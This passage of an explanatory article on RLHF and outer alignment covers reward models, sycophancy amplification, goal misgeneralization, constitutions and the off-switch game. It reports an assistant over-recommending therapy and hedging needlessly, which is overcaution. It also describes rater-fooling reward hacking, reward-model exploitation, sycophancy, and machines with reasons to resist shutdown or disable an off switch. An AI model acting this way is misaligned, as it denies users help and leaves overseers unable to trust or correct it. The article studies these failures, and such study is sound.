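# Human feedback as the anchor for AI values: training on approval and oversight by society

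## What outer alignment is and how training on human feedback works

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of its output. People compare the system's answers, a separate network learns to predict which ones they prefer, and the developer trains the system to give answers that this network scores highly. The method grew out of research on video games and simulated robots. It became widely known in late 2022, when OpenAI named it as the technique behind ChatGPT. Anthropic, Google and Meta have also used it to train their chatbots.

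Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is an attempt to solve what AI safety researchers call outer alignment, the problem of making the goal a system is trained on match what people want from it. Developers usually train the model again on new judgments gathered after people start using it, and they rely on users, the press, courts and regulators to object if something goes wrong. Human approval is meant to serve as an anchor that keeps the system near human values as the system and the world change. How well this works depends on how training uses approval and on which part of the alignment problem approval can address.

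### Outer and inner alignment

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguished two possible gaps between what programmers want and what their system does. Outer alignment concerns the gap between the programmers' intention and the objective they train on, and inner alignment concerns the gap between that objective and the one the finished system pursues. Hubinger and colleagues applied the term "inner alignment" only to systems that search internally through possible plans or outputs for ones that score well, and they stressed that many trained networks may not do this. Later writers use the term more loosely. The survey *AI Deception* (2025), for instance, treats inner alignment as the problem that remains for any model once its reward is perfect.

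A robotic hand is a simple example of outer alignment failing. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which researchers trained the hand to grasp an object in a three-dimensional environment, while the raters (the people who judge behaviour for training) saw only flat images. The hand learned to move into the raters' line of sight to the object, which looked like grasping on screen and so earned approval. The training worked as designed, but the reward was faulty because it depended on how the scene looked.

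Inner alignment can fail even when the reward has no such fault. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that earns a reward of 1 for reaching a door in a maze, in a training set where every door happens to be red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" then earn the same reward in every training maze. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to a door or to a red object. More feedback on the training mazes, however accurate, could not settle which.

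Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found this happening in trained systems. They rewarded an agent for visiting coloured spheres in the right order, and during training they paired it with a bot that visited them in that order. When they swapped in a bot that always took a wrong order, the agent skilfully avoided obstacles to follow it and collected repeated negative rewards, even though it could observe them. It had learned to follow its partner. An agent that moved at random would have scored around 0 or 1, so the trained agent's competence made its score worse. Language models show milder versions. Shah and colleagues gave the 280-billion-parameter model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for the values of two unknowns before doing a sum. When they then gave it 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, it asked "What's 6?". *Measuring Reward Hacking and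 Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes models trained on multiple-choice questions whose correct answer was always option A. The models learned to pick that position, even though every reward was correct.

Perfect feedback would therefore settle outer alignment but leave inner alignment open, though it would still help with inner alignment if it covered the right situations. In another of Shah and colleagues' experiments, an agent collected apples while monsters chased it, and could pick up shields. When trained on episodes of 25 steps, in which monsters were nearly always present, it kept collecting shields long after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on episodes of 100 steps had experienced periods without monsters, and it went back to collecting apples. The broader training fixed the problem, but somebody had to know which situation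 was missing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) adds that the two failures can occur together, when an imperfect goal also generalises badly.

### Learning the goal from comparisons

Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that turns what happens into a number for the system to maximise. In chess or an Atari game, the rules supply one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. The formula would have to use the robot's sensor readings, and no known function of those readings captures what people mean by "clean". A rough substitute, such as a rule against visible crumbs, would also reward a robot that throws a cloth over them. A formula for "act well" is even harder to write, because a good answer to a frightened patient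 and a good answer to a tax question have no measurable feature in common that a programmer could specify.

People can often recognise good behaviour that they cannot define. They could demonstrate it for the system to imitate, but this fails for a robot with many joints and a body quite unlike a human one. Scoring everything the system does would take too much of their time, because such systems learn from hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. A team from OpenAI and DeepMind instead had people judge a small sample of behaviour and trained a network to predict their judgments. The network's predictions then served as the reward for everything else the system did.

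In the experiments, contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, watched pairs of video clips lasting a second or two, and said which clip they preferred. A typical answer took three to five seconds. The researchers asked for comparisons because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. On eight simulated robotics tasks, 700 human comparisons brought the agents close to performing as well as agents trained on the true reward. Results were more mixed on the seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons. Human feedback outperformed ordinary training on the driving game Enduro, but on Qbert the agent never learned to clear the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing. The researchers also used 900 comparisons, in under an hour, to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, for which nobody had a reward formula.

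In one variation, Christiano and colleagues collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents drifted into behaviour that those comparisons had not covered. In Pong, one agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and played endless identical rallies. The researchers concluded that people have to keep giving feedback while the system learns.

They could see all this because the games and robotics tasks had true scores, hidden from the agent, that they could use to check what it had learned. A conversation has no such score, so for much of what a chatbot does, human judgment is both the training signal and the test.

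### The pipeline, step by step

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, and Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the version that became standard. The developer starts from a base model, a network that has learned to continue text from the web. Lambert gave one such model the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", and its output named George W. Bush, then moved on to a Florida governor, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. So the developer first trains the model on examples of questions with good answers, roughly ten thousand of them in the early recipes, until it replies as an assistant would.

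The developer then has the model produce two or more answers to each of many prompts, and raters mark the answer they prefer. The raters may have a page of instructions from the developer and very little time. Some feedback comes from users of the finished product, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button.

The next step turns these choices into numbers. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with its last layer altered to output a single score, learns to give preferred answers higher scores. The standard link between scores and choices is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

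$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers to it, and $r(x,y)$ is the score that the reward model gives answer $y$. The left-hand side is the probability that a rater prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $e$ is the constant, about 2.718. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as the score of $y_1$ rises further above that of $y_2$. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess players, where the difference between two ratings predicts who will win.

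Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' choices as closely as possible. Each comparison adds a loss of $-\ln P$, where $\ln$ is the natural logarithm and $P$ is the probability the reward model assigned to the rater's choice. The loss is 0.11 when that probability was 90% and 2.30 when it was 10%, so confident mistakes add a lot to the total loss.

The formula uses only differences between scores, so adding 5 to the score of every answer changes no prediction. A score of zero therefore doesn't mean "acceptable", and when a rater picks the less bad of two bad answers, the comparison doesn't record that both were bad. The formula also assumes that a rater's choices follow one underlying scale of quality, with some noise. Casper and colleagues point out that the whole procedure relies on this simplified model of a human, and that the scale it recovers measures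 approval, which can differ from what is desirable.

Last comes the training of the language model itself. Researchers call the model in this role the policy and write it $\pi(y \mid x)$, the probability of each possible answer $y$ to the prompt $x$. The policy answers fresh prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the aim as

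$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] \; - \; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi_0(\cdot \mid x)\right)$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's answers. ($\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average, here over answers drawn from the policy.) The second term is a penalty for straying from $\pi_0$, the model as it was before this step. It measures the distance by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

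$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\,\ln\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}$$

This is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy comes to favour answers that the starting model rarely gave. The number $\beta$ sets the optimisation pressure, which is how far training pushes the policy towards high reward. A larger $\beta$ gives the penalty less weight and lets the policy move further from the starting model. Lambert and *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* instead put $\beta$ in front of the penalty, so a larger value there means less movement.

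The penalty is there because the reward model is only an estimate, and a policy with no restraint would chase its errors. The best policy under this aim has an exact form:

$$\pi_\beta(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

Training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, and $Z(x)$ scales the results so they add up to 1. Shapira and colleagues treat this as an ideal that real algorithms approach when they run for long enough on a flexible enough model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) used the same solution to avoid needing a separate reward model. Because the formula ties reward to policy, a developer can fit the policy directly to the comparisons.

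According to Lambert, by 2026 RLHF is only one of several components of this stage of training. Another is reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics and code, which takes a growing share of the computing power. He also describes a shift from human to synthetic data, with AI models supplying some of the judgments. Human preferences are still used mainly for things no program can verify, such as tone, tact and the choice of what to say, which include much of what people mean by values.

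### What training does to a 70% majority

Suppose a prompt has just two possible answers, A and B, and 70% of raters prefer A. The odds of a rater choosing A are then 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33. By the Bradley–Terry formula, these odds equal $e$ raised to the gap between the two answers' scores, so the gap is $\ln(0.7/0.3)$, about 0.85.

The exact solution above then implies that the trained policy's odds of giving A are the starting model's odds multiplied by $2.33^{\beta}$.

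| $\beta$ | Share of A, from a 50% start | Share of A, from a 10% start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 70% | 21% |
| 3 | 93% | 59% |
| 10 | 99.98% | 99.8% |

At $\beta = 1$ the policy reproduces the raters' split, though only because it started at 50/50. At $\beta = 3$ it gives A about 93% of the time, so the three in ten raters who wanted B would see it about once in fourteen answers. This happens even though nobody has made a mistake and the raters' opinions have not changed. The fit treats the 70/30 split as a noisy measurement of how much better A is, and training then shifts the policy towards the better answer by an amount that grows with $\beta$.

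The penalty does hold the policy back a little. Suppose A scores 0.847 and B scores 0. At $\beta = 3$, a policy that always gave A would get 0.847 minus a penalty of 0.231, or 0.616. The policy that gives A 93% of the time does better, with 0.785 minus 0.144, or about 0.641. But at this setting the penalty preserves only the remaining 7% for B, and a larger $\beta$ shrinks that share toward zero.

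A cruder way of using a reward model has the same effect. In best-of-$N$ sampling, the system draws $N$ answers and returns the one with the highest score. From the same 50/50 start, with $N = 3$, it returns A if at least one of the three answers is A, which happens 87.5% of the time. That percentage is the same whether 99% or 51% of raters preferred A.

This arithmetic is the same whatever A and B contain. If B corrects a user's mistake, A goes along with it, and raters lean towards A, training amplifies that preference just as it would amplify a preference for shorter paragraphs. The resulting habit of telling users what they want to hear when it is not accurate or warranted is called sycophancy. Overoptimisation is a broader term for training a model so hard on a proxy (a measurable stand-in for what people really want) that it gets worse at what they want. The reward model is such a proxy,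 and a small error in it can matter more as $\beta$ rises.

### The training loop and the societal loop

The training loop described so far runs from raters and users to the model. It uses comparisons and button presses to change the model's parameters, and in practice developers repeat it many times. It can take in very large numbers of judgments, but only on the question developers ask, which is usually some version of "which of these answers is better?" Raters cannot use it to object that the instructions are wrong, that the wrong people are doing the rating, or that the company should not have released the product.

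Objections like those reach the developer through the societal loop, which runs from the public and its institutions to the developer. For example, a newspaper reports a harm, a court hears a claim, a regulator demands documents, or customers leave. The developer then decides what to change, which may be the raters' instructions, the data, $\beta$, or whether to sell the model at all. This loop is slower and far less regular, and it needs information that is often held inside the company. Casper and colleagues therefore propose that developers disclose details of how they carry out RLHF, so that outsiders can audit the process and hold developers to account.

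Training on human approval and oversight by society can back each other up. When raters reward flattery, a journalist or researcher may still notice it and force a correction. But both depend on a person seeing what a system did and judging it wrong, so they can miss the same faults. A fault that pleases raters may also please the public, and one that raters cannot detect may also escape a regulator.

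## How repeated feedback is meant to keep a system in line with people's values

Neither loop corrects anything until a person notices a problem. Defenders of human feedback accept this, but argue that people notice many things nobody could have put into a rule beforehand, and that a developer who keeps asking them can keep correcting the system.

### The case for asking repeatedly

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe a fault of this kind at Anthropic. At one stage, many versions of their assistant recommended therapy or professional help to users who expressed any displeasure. This would have been an odd thing to forbid in advance, but the researchers noticed it, worked out a likely cause, and partly fixed it by changing the mix of prompts in training. A developer who works this way can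 correct faults without having foreseen them, but still has to recognise them and train again.

The raters in that project had no definitions either. Bai and colleagues asked them to choose the more helpful and honest of two answers, and left them to decide what those words meant. The reward model trained on their choices picked the better answer in 86% of comparisons in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, which Anthropic researchers had prepared. People who took the same test for another research group averaged 75%. So the reward model could learn a usable standard from the raters' choices, even though nobody had written one down. Its worst mistakes concerned honesty. For example, it scored a fluent account of American presidential elections that gave the wrong number of electors much higher than an answer that admitted ignorance.

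One round of comparisons soon goes out of date because training changes the model's answers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) explains that the first reward model learns from the answers of an untrained policy, most of which are poor. As the policy improves, it produces answers better than nearly anything in that data, and the reward model's scores for them become unreliable. To correct this, developers show raters the new policy's answers, retrain the reward model on the raters' choices, and then train the policy again. Christiano and colleagues had already seen the need for repeated feedback in their Pong experiment.

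Repeated feedback also lets the training target change as people's values change. If users who once liked long, cautious answers come to want short ones, the next round of comparisons will reflect that without anyone rewriting the objective. A formula fixed at the start would keep rewarding length. A harder problem is that the system itself may partly cause people's values to change.

### The early evidence

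Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported one of the first large tests of RLHF on a general-purpose language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The team included Paul Christiano and Jan Leike, who had worked on the robotics and Atari experiments. They began with GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model that often ignored instructions or made things up. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for about 13,000 prompts and ranked GPT-3's attempts for 33,000. Each ranking covered four to nine answers, and a ranking of nine yields 36 pairwise comparisons. The team then ran reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts from customers and named the result InstructGPT.

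Raters preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt containing worked examples, raters still preferred InstructGPT 71% of the time. They even preferred a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should add nothing to the text supplied, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time and GPT-3 41%. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when prompted to be respectful, but it had no advantage without that instruction, and it was much more toxic than GPT-3 when prompted to be toxic. It did no better than GPT-3 on tests of social bias.

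Ouyang and colleagues also hired raters who had supplied none of the training data, and they preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as the original raters. The model had therefore learned more than the original raters' quirks, though the new raters came from the same vendors. More seriously, most of these figures rest on raters' judgments, which were also the training signal. Casper and colleagues point out that training and evaluation tend to fail together when both rely on human judgment.

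InstructGPT provides only weak evidence about whether repeated feedback works. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that a developer could repeat the cycle continuously, but most of their comparisons came from models that had not yet been through reinforcement learning. They did find faults that another round might fix. For example, when asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT generated a statement that nobody could accurately predict the outcome, along with a list of the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this happened because they had told raters to reward humility. They expected to greatly reduce the fault by collecting new examples designed to provoke it.

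Bai and colleagues tested repeated feedback by updating their models roughly once a week for about five weeks. Each time, raters held open-ended conversations with the team's best policies and chose between two replies at every turn. The team added these comparisons to the existing pool, then trained a new reward model and a new policy on the whole pool. They collected 22,000 new comparisons this way.

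An experiment on the older data had shown why fresh comparisons might help. The researchers split the data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting that model's errors.

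Raters clearly preferred the policy from the weekly cycle to an earlier one trained only on old data, but the newer policy also had about 20% more data and better training settings. To control for this, Bai and colleagues trained two policies with the same settings and the same total amount of data. One learned from about 44,000 comparisons of answers by the first model, and the other from a mixture of about 15,000 comparisons each from the first model, best-of-$N$ sampling and the weekly cycle. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

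This is good evidence that comparisons of newer, better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons of old ones. It doesn't isolate the effect of weekly retraining, because a third of the mixture came from best-of-$N$ sampling and the researchers thought the quality of their raters had probably improved during the project. The weekly data contained only comparisons for helpfulness, so the experiment isn't evidence that repeated feedback makes a model less harmful.

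Human comparisons had helped cause the therapy episode. To collect data on harm, Bai and colleagues had raters try to provoke the model and then choose the *more* harmful of two replies. Those choices trained the reward model on what to avoid, but provided little information about what a good reply to a troubling message looks like. The policy could easily score well by refusing or giving a referral. The reward model rated its answers highly for harmlessness, though the researchers could see that they were nearly useless. The correction came from people looking at the system's behaviour as a whole, outside the comparisons.

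Reinforcement learning makes a policy's answers less varied, and raters can't choose an answer that the policy no longer produces. Casper and colleagues describe how this can entrench a mistake over repeated rounds of feedback. Features that the reward model overrates become more common in each new batch of answers and features that it underrates disappear, so later feedback is less and less likely to reverse the error. Bai and colleagues tried to limit this by showing raters several versions of the model at once.

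Casper and colleagues note that a developer who collects new comparisons too often wastes information in the old ones, while one who waits too long lets the policy drift to where the reward model is unreliable. More rounds also take more money and time. Whether the system can follow changing opinions depends on how the developer treats old data. By the end of the five weeks, Bai and colleagues had 96,000 older comparisons for helpfulness and 22,000 new ones. If people had changed their minds in the meantime, the old choices would have outnumbered the new by more than four to one.

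### Why a system might accept correction

All of this assumes that the developer can retrain the system or turn it off. A sufficiently capable system might have a reason to prevent that. A robot whose goal is to fetch coffee can't do so once it's switched off, so staying on serves its goal even if it has no survival instinct. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked what would give a machine a reason not to disable its off switch.

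They used a type of model now known as an assistance game. A human and a machine share one objective, which is whatever the human wants, but only the human knows what that is. The machine has to learn it from what the human does. In the off-switch game, the machine is considering an action worth $U$ to the human, where $U$ may be negative, and it has three options. It can act at once, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait, which leaves the human free to stop it. A rational human allows the action when $U$ is at least 0 and otherwise presses the switch. The machine's gain from waiting, compared with its best alternative, is then

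$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[\max(U,0)] - \max(\mathbb{E}[U],\,0)$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the machine's beliefs about $U$. This is never negative. It is above zero whenever the machine thinks that the action might be good and might be bad.

Suppose an assistant is about to delete some old files. It estimates an 80% chance that the user wants them gone, in which case deleting them is worth 10, and a 20% chance that the user still needs them, in which case deleting them is worth −20. Deleting without asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 20 = 4$ on average. If the assistant asks first, the user allows the deletion only if they want the files gone, so asking is worth $0.8 \times 10 = 8$ on average. Asking therefore gains 4, even though the assistant already thought deletion was probably right.

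The gain exists because the user's answer carries information about $U$. If the switch went off at random, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options. The gain also shrinks as the assistant becomes more certain. The last column of the table below shows how often the user can answer wrongly before asking becomes worse than acting, assuming a fixed error rate.

| Chance that the user needs the files | Value of deleting at once | Value of asking first | Gain from asking | Highest user error rate at which asking still pays |
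|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 4.0 | 33% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 0% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0 | 0% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues worked with a more realistic pattern of mistakes, in which people err mostly when little is at stake. They also derived a general formula for a machine whose beliefs about $U$ follow a bell curve with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$:

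$$\Delta = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[q'(U)] - |\mu|\,\Pr(C)$$

Here $q(U)$ is the probability that the human allows an action worth $U$, and $q'(U)$ is how fast that probability rises as the action gets better. $\Pr(C)$ is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess. The first term grows with the machine's uncertainty and with how closely the human's decisions follow what is good for them. The second is the expected loss if the human overruled the machine at random. The machine does better to defer when the first term is larger. The researchers give a counterexample of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child an off switch because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgment is poor.

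Later work has relaxed these assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) allows for any machine beliefs and any pattern of human error, and proves that the machine's choice depends on just five statistics. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, modelled an imperfectly rational human who sends the machine messages about their preferences. They again found that the machine leaves the switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the human wants.

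### When the system has nothing left to learn

The last row of the table shows the main objection. Once the assistant is certain, it gains nothing by asking, and it does worse by asking if the user ever makes mistakes. AI safety researchers call this the problem of fully updated deference. The assistant's incentive to accept correction comes from its uncertainty, which shrinks as it learns.

A machine that has really learned what people want has little need for correction, although Hadfield-Menell and colleagues observe that the human may still know some fact about the world that the machine lacks. A machine that is certain and wrong is a more serious danger. The off-switch game assumes that the machine's beliefs match the true odds. Suppose instead that the assistant has concluded there is no chance the user will need the files, when the true chance is 20%. It expects no benefit from asking,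 so it deletes them. On average this is worth 4 to the user, whereas asking would have been worth 8. A bad theory of how people's choices reflect their wishes could produce such false certainty, and more data interpreted through the same theory might only strengthen it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the machine is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If designers kept it permanently unsure, the extra doubt would make it less useful, especially when it has many actions to choose from. They also acknowledged that the machine in their model can learn only from the human's decision. A machine with other sources of information might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs elsewhere, and then decide.

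Ordinary RLHF doesn't meet the conditions of the off-switch result. The reward model gives each answer a single score, which stays fixed while the policy trains. The policy doesn't represent the score as an estimate that a person's objection might revise. Averaging several reward models wouldn't change this. As Hadfield-Menell and colleagues explain, a system that can't learn any more about its reward behaves exactly as if the average of the possible rewards were the true one. Casper and colleagues describe research that uses uncertainty about the reward, for instance by training several reward models and requesting more human judgments where the models disagree.

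In ordinary RLHF, it is the developer who doubts whether the system has learned people's values, and who responds by gathering more comparisons. A chatbot trained this way may well accept correction, but it does so because raters preferred answers that accepted it. Like other learned habits, this one may fail in unfamiliar situations.

### Training practice in 2025 and 2026

Asking people to judge answers one at a time is slow, and developers now leave many of these judgments to AI systems that use written guidance. A behaviour specification states how a developer wants its model to act. OpenAI calls its specification the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution.

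In late 2022, Anthropic's researchers introduced Constitutional AI, a way of training on such principles. The model drafts an answer, criticises the draft against a written principle and rewrites it, and the developer trains the model on the rewritten answers. Next, a model compares pairs of answers according to the principles. The developer trains the reward model on these choices, and reinforcement learning proceeds as before. In the original version, AI judgments replaced human ones for harmlessness, but people still compared answers for helpfulness.

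Anthropic published its first constitution for its Claude models in May 2023. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI ‘constitution’ for Claude* (2026), the company found that Claude struggled to apply the guidelines to situations they didn't mention. In January 2026, Anthropic replaced the first constitution with *Claude’s Constitution* (2026). *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) describes a shift from rigid rules to reasoning from principles, with a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping to make biological weapons.

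Azar reports that Anthropic uses Claude's constitution both to create training data and to rank answers. Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Updates Claude's 'Constitution' in Response to Rising Ethical Concerns* adds that Claude itself writes many kinds of training data from it. There is some outside evidence that Claude learns the text. Willison (2026), in *Claude's new constitution*, recounts how Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long account of its values in late 2025, before Anthropic had published it. Amanda Askell of Anthropic confirmed that the document was part of Claude's training. The published version is more than 35,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) long. Reproducing the text doesn't show that Claude acts on it, and Anthropic cautions that Claude's outputs might not always live up to the constitution. Anthropic explains its thinking at such length because it expects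 explanations to instil good values better than bare instructions would.

Written principles bring back part of the difficulty that RLHF was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to say in advance what good behaviour is. Ordinary language is far more flexible than a reward formula, but it still can't cover every case. Caputo (2026), in *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, compares an AI model to a judge whose statutes and precedents don't settle the case. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that lawmakers don't know what facts will arise and haven't settled what they want. Legal systems cope by deciding new cases and learning from them. Anthropic made a similar correction when it replaced its 2023 constitution, revising the principles after seeing how the model applied them.

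AI judges also need checking. Casper and colleagues cite three experiments in which people disagreed with AI feedback up to 10%, 22% and 46% of the time. They argue that AI feedback can't be a complete solution, because the developer would first have to make sure that the AI giving the feedback was aligned. AI feedback also depends on people, who wrote the text the AI learned from and choose its instructions.

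For mathematics and code, developers can often train a model without using human approval as the reward. Instead, a program runs the code against tests or compares the answer with a known one, and the result is the reward. Flattery doesn't raise this reward, but someone still has to write good tests. Even a correct reward can teach a model the wrong thing, as happened with the models that learned to choose option A.

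People have fewer judgments left to make, but each one has more effect. They write the principles, sometimes with suggestions from the public. They also compare answers where tone and tact matter, check the AI judges, and watch what happens after release, when users find faults that testing missed. A badly worded principle can affect every comparison an AI judge makes with it, while a careless rater spoils only a few.

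### Progress on outer alignment, or a restatement of it?

AI safety researchers disagree about whether RLHF has made any progress on outer alignment. Some, writing mostly on the field's online forums, say it has only renamed the problem. Reinforcement learning was their standard example of why outer alignment is hard, because the system maximises whatever reward it receives and nobody knows which reward to give. In RLHF, people supply the reward. These critics argue that this doesn't settle whether the reward is the right one, because someone must still decide which people to ask, what instructions to give them, how long they should think, and what they should do when they can't tell which answer is better.

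Ouyang and colleagues take the opposite view, for practical reasons. RLHF made models more useful to OpenAI's customers than a hundredfold increase in size did, and training the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3. The model also followed some instructions in other languages and answered questions about code, although its training data contained very little of either. This ability to generalize matters because people can't supervise every task. They argue that working on real systems shows researchers which techniques fail, and that RLHF is a component of several proposals for supervising AI systems more capable than people. They concede that their experiments don't address the problems that would arise only with such systems.

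The two sides are partly talking about different tasks. When people can tell a good result from a bad one but can't define it, as with the simulated robot's backflip, replacing a formula with comparisons solves a problem. The critics' objection is strongest when people can't tell good results from bad ones. RLHF then trains a system to produce results that look good to them, and repeating the procedure doesn't reveal whether those results are good.

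In their survey, Casper and colleagues take a position between these two and try to identify which of RLHF's problems more work could fix. They call a problem tractable if better methods within RLHF could address it, and fundamental if solving it would require a method other than RLHF, though they admit that the boundary isn't sharp. They class unrepresentative raters and careless mistakes as tractable. The fundamental problems include people's inability to judge difficult work and systems' ability to mislead them.

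Comparisons also don't record how much better one answer is than another. In an example from Casper and colleagues, raters always recognise that one kind of action is worth 1. A second kind is worth 10 when raters recognise its value, but they do so only 40% of the time and otherwise judge it worthless. Raters will therefore choose the first kind in 60% of comparisons, even though the second is worth at least 4 on average. Collecting ten times as many comparisons would only give a more precise estimate of the 60% figure.

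Casper and colleagues conclude that RLHF is useful but that developers shouldn't rely on it alone. They recommend combining it with other safeguards that fail in different ways, such as outside audits, deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, and tools for examining a model's internal workings. They warn that such safeguards may be hard to find, because many of RLHF's problems also affect other methods.

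## Theory: what training does with errors in human judgment

The harm from raters' mistakes depends on what training does with them. Shapira and colleagues studied raters who can read the whole answer but tend to favor answers that agree with the user. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, studied raters who would judge well if they saw everything that happened, but see only part of it.

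### When training increases a behaviour

Suppose a user asks a chatbot whether muscle turns into fat when people stop exercising, and adds that they think it does. It doesn't, but some of the starting model's answers will agree with the user, while others will correct them. Shapira and colleagues worked out when training makes the agreeing answers more common.

Under the exact solution given earlier, training multiplies the starting probability of each answer by a weight, $e^{\beta r}$, and then rescales. A behaviour therefore spreads if the answers that show it have above-average weights. To put this precisely, let $g(x,y)$ measure the behaviour, for instance 1 if the answer endorses the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Theorem 1 of the paper is then

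$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[g] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_0}\left(g,\, e^{\beta r}\right)}{Z(x)}$$

The left-hand side is the change in the behaviour between the starting model $\pi_0$ and the trained policy $\pi_\beta$. $\mathrm{Cov}$ is the covariance across the starting model's answers, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. $Z(x)$ is the average weight and is always positive, so the change has the same sign as the covariance. Training therefore increases a behaviour exactly when it is positively correlated, under the starting model, with the exponentially weighted reward.

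The formula becomes simpler when every answer either shows the behaviour or doesn't. Let $p$ be the share of the starting model's answers that show it, $m_1$ the average weight of those answers, and $m_0$ the average weight of the rest. Then

$$p_\beta - p = \frac{p(1-p)(m_1 - m_0)}{p\,m_1 + (1-p)\,m_0}$$

where $p_\beta$ is the share after training. Say that 20% of the starting model's answers agree that muscle turns into fat, and that these all score 1 while the corrections score 0. At $\beta = 1$, $m_1$ is $e$, or about 2.72, and $m_0$ is 1. The change is $0.2 \times 0.8 \times 1.72 / 1.34$, or about 0.20, which takes the share of agreeing answers to about 40%. At $\beta = 3$, $m_1$ is about 20.1 and the share reaches 83%.

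Training barely changes a model that is already sure of its answer, because the term $p(1-p)$ is then close to zero. For example, if the model corrects the user almost every time, $p$ is close to zero and training has very little agreement to multiply. The table shows the share of agreeing answers after training with the same one-point gap in scores.

| Share before training | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 3$ | $\beta = 10$ |
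|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 83% | 99.98% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 17% | 99.6% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.0% | 96% |

Shapira and colleagues write that confidence effectively eliminates the amplification. That may need qualifying, since in the last column enough optimisation pressure overcomes even a starting probability of 0.1%. But that column describes the ideal solution, and a real training run may never sample, and so never reward, an answer that rare.

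Scores usually vary within each group too, so the direction of the change can depend on $\beta$. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 99% of the agreeing answers score 0 and the remaining 1% are so charming that they score 3. The agreeing answers have a much lower average score, and training at $\beta = 1$ cuts their share from 20% to about 10%. At $\beta = 3$, however, the few charming answers get so much weight that the share rises to about 51%. A developer who trained gently and saw sycophancy fall could find that training harder makes it rise. One can predict the direction from the two groups' average scores only when $\beta$ is small.

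Best-of-$N$ sampling follows a similar rule, in which an answer's weight depends on how its score ranks among the starting model's answers. A larger $N$ puts more of the weight on the highest-scoring answers.

### How the bias gets into the reward

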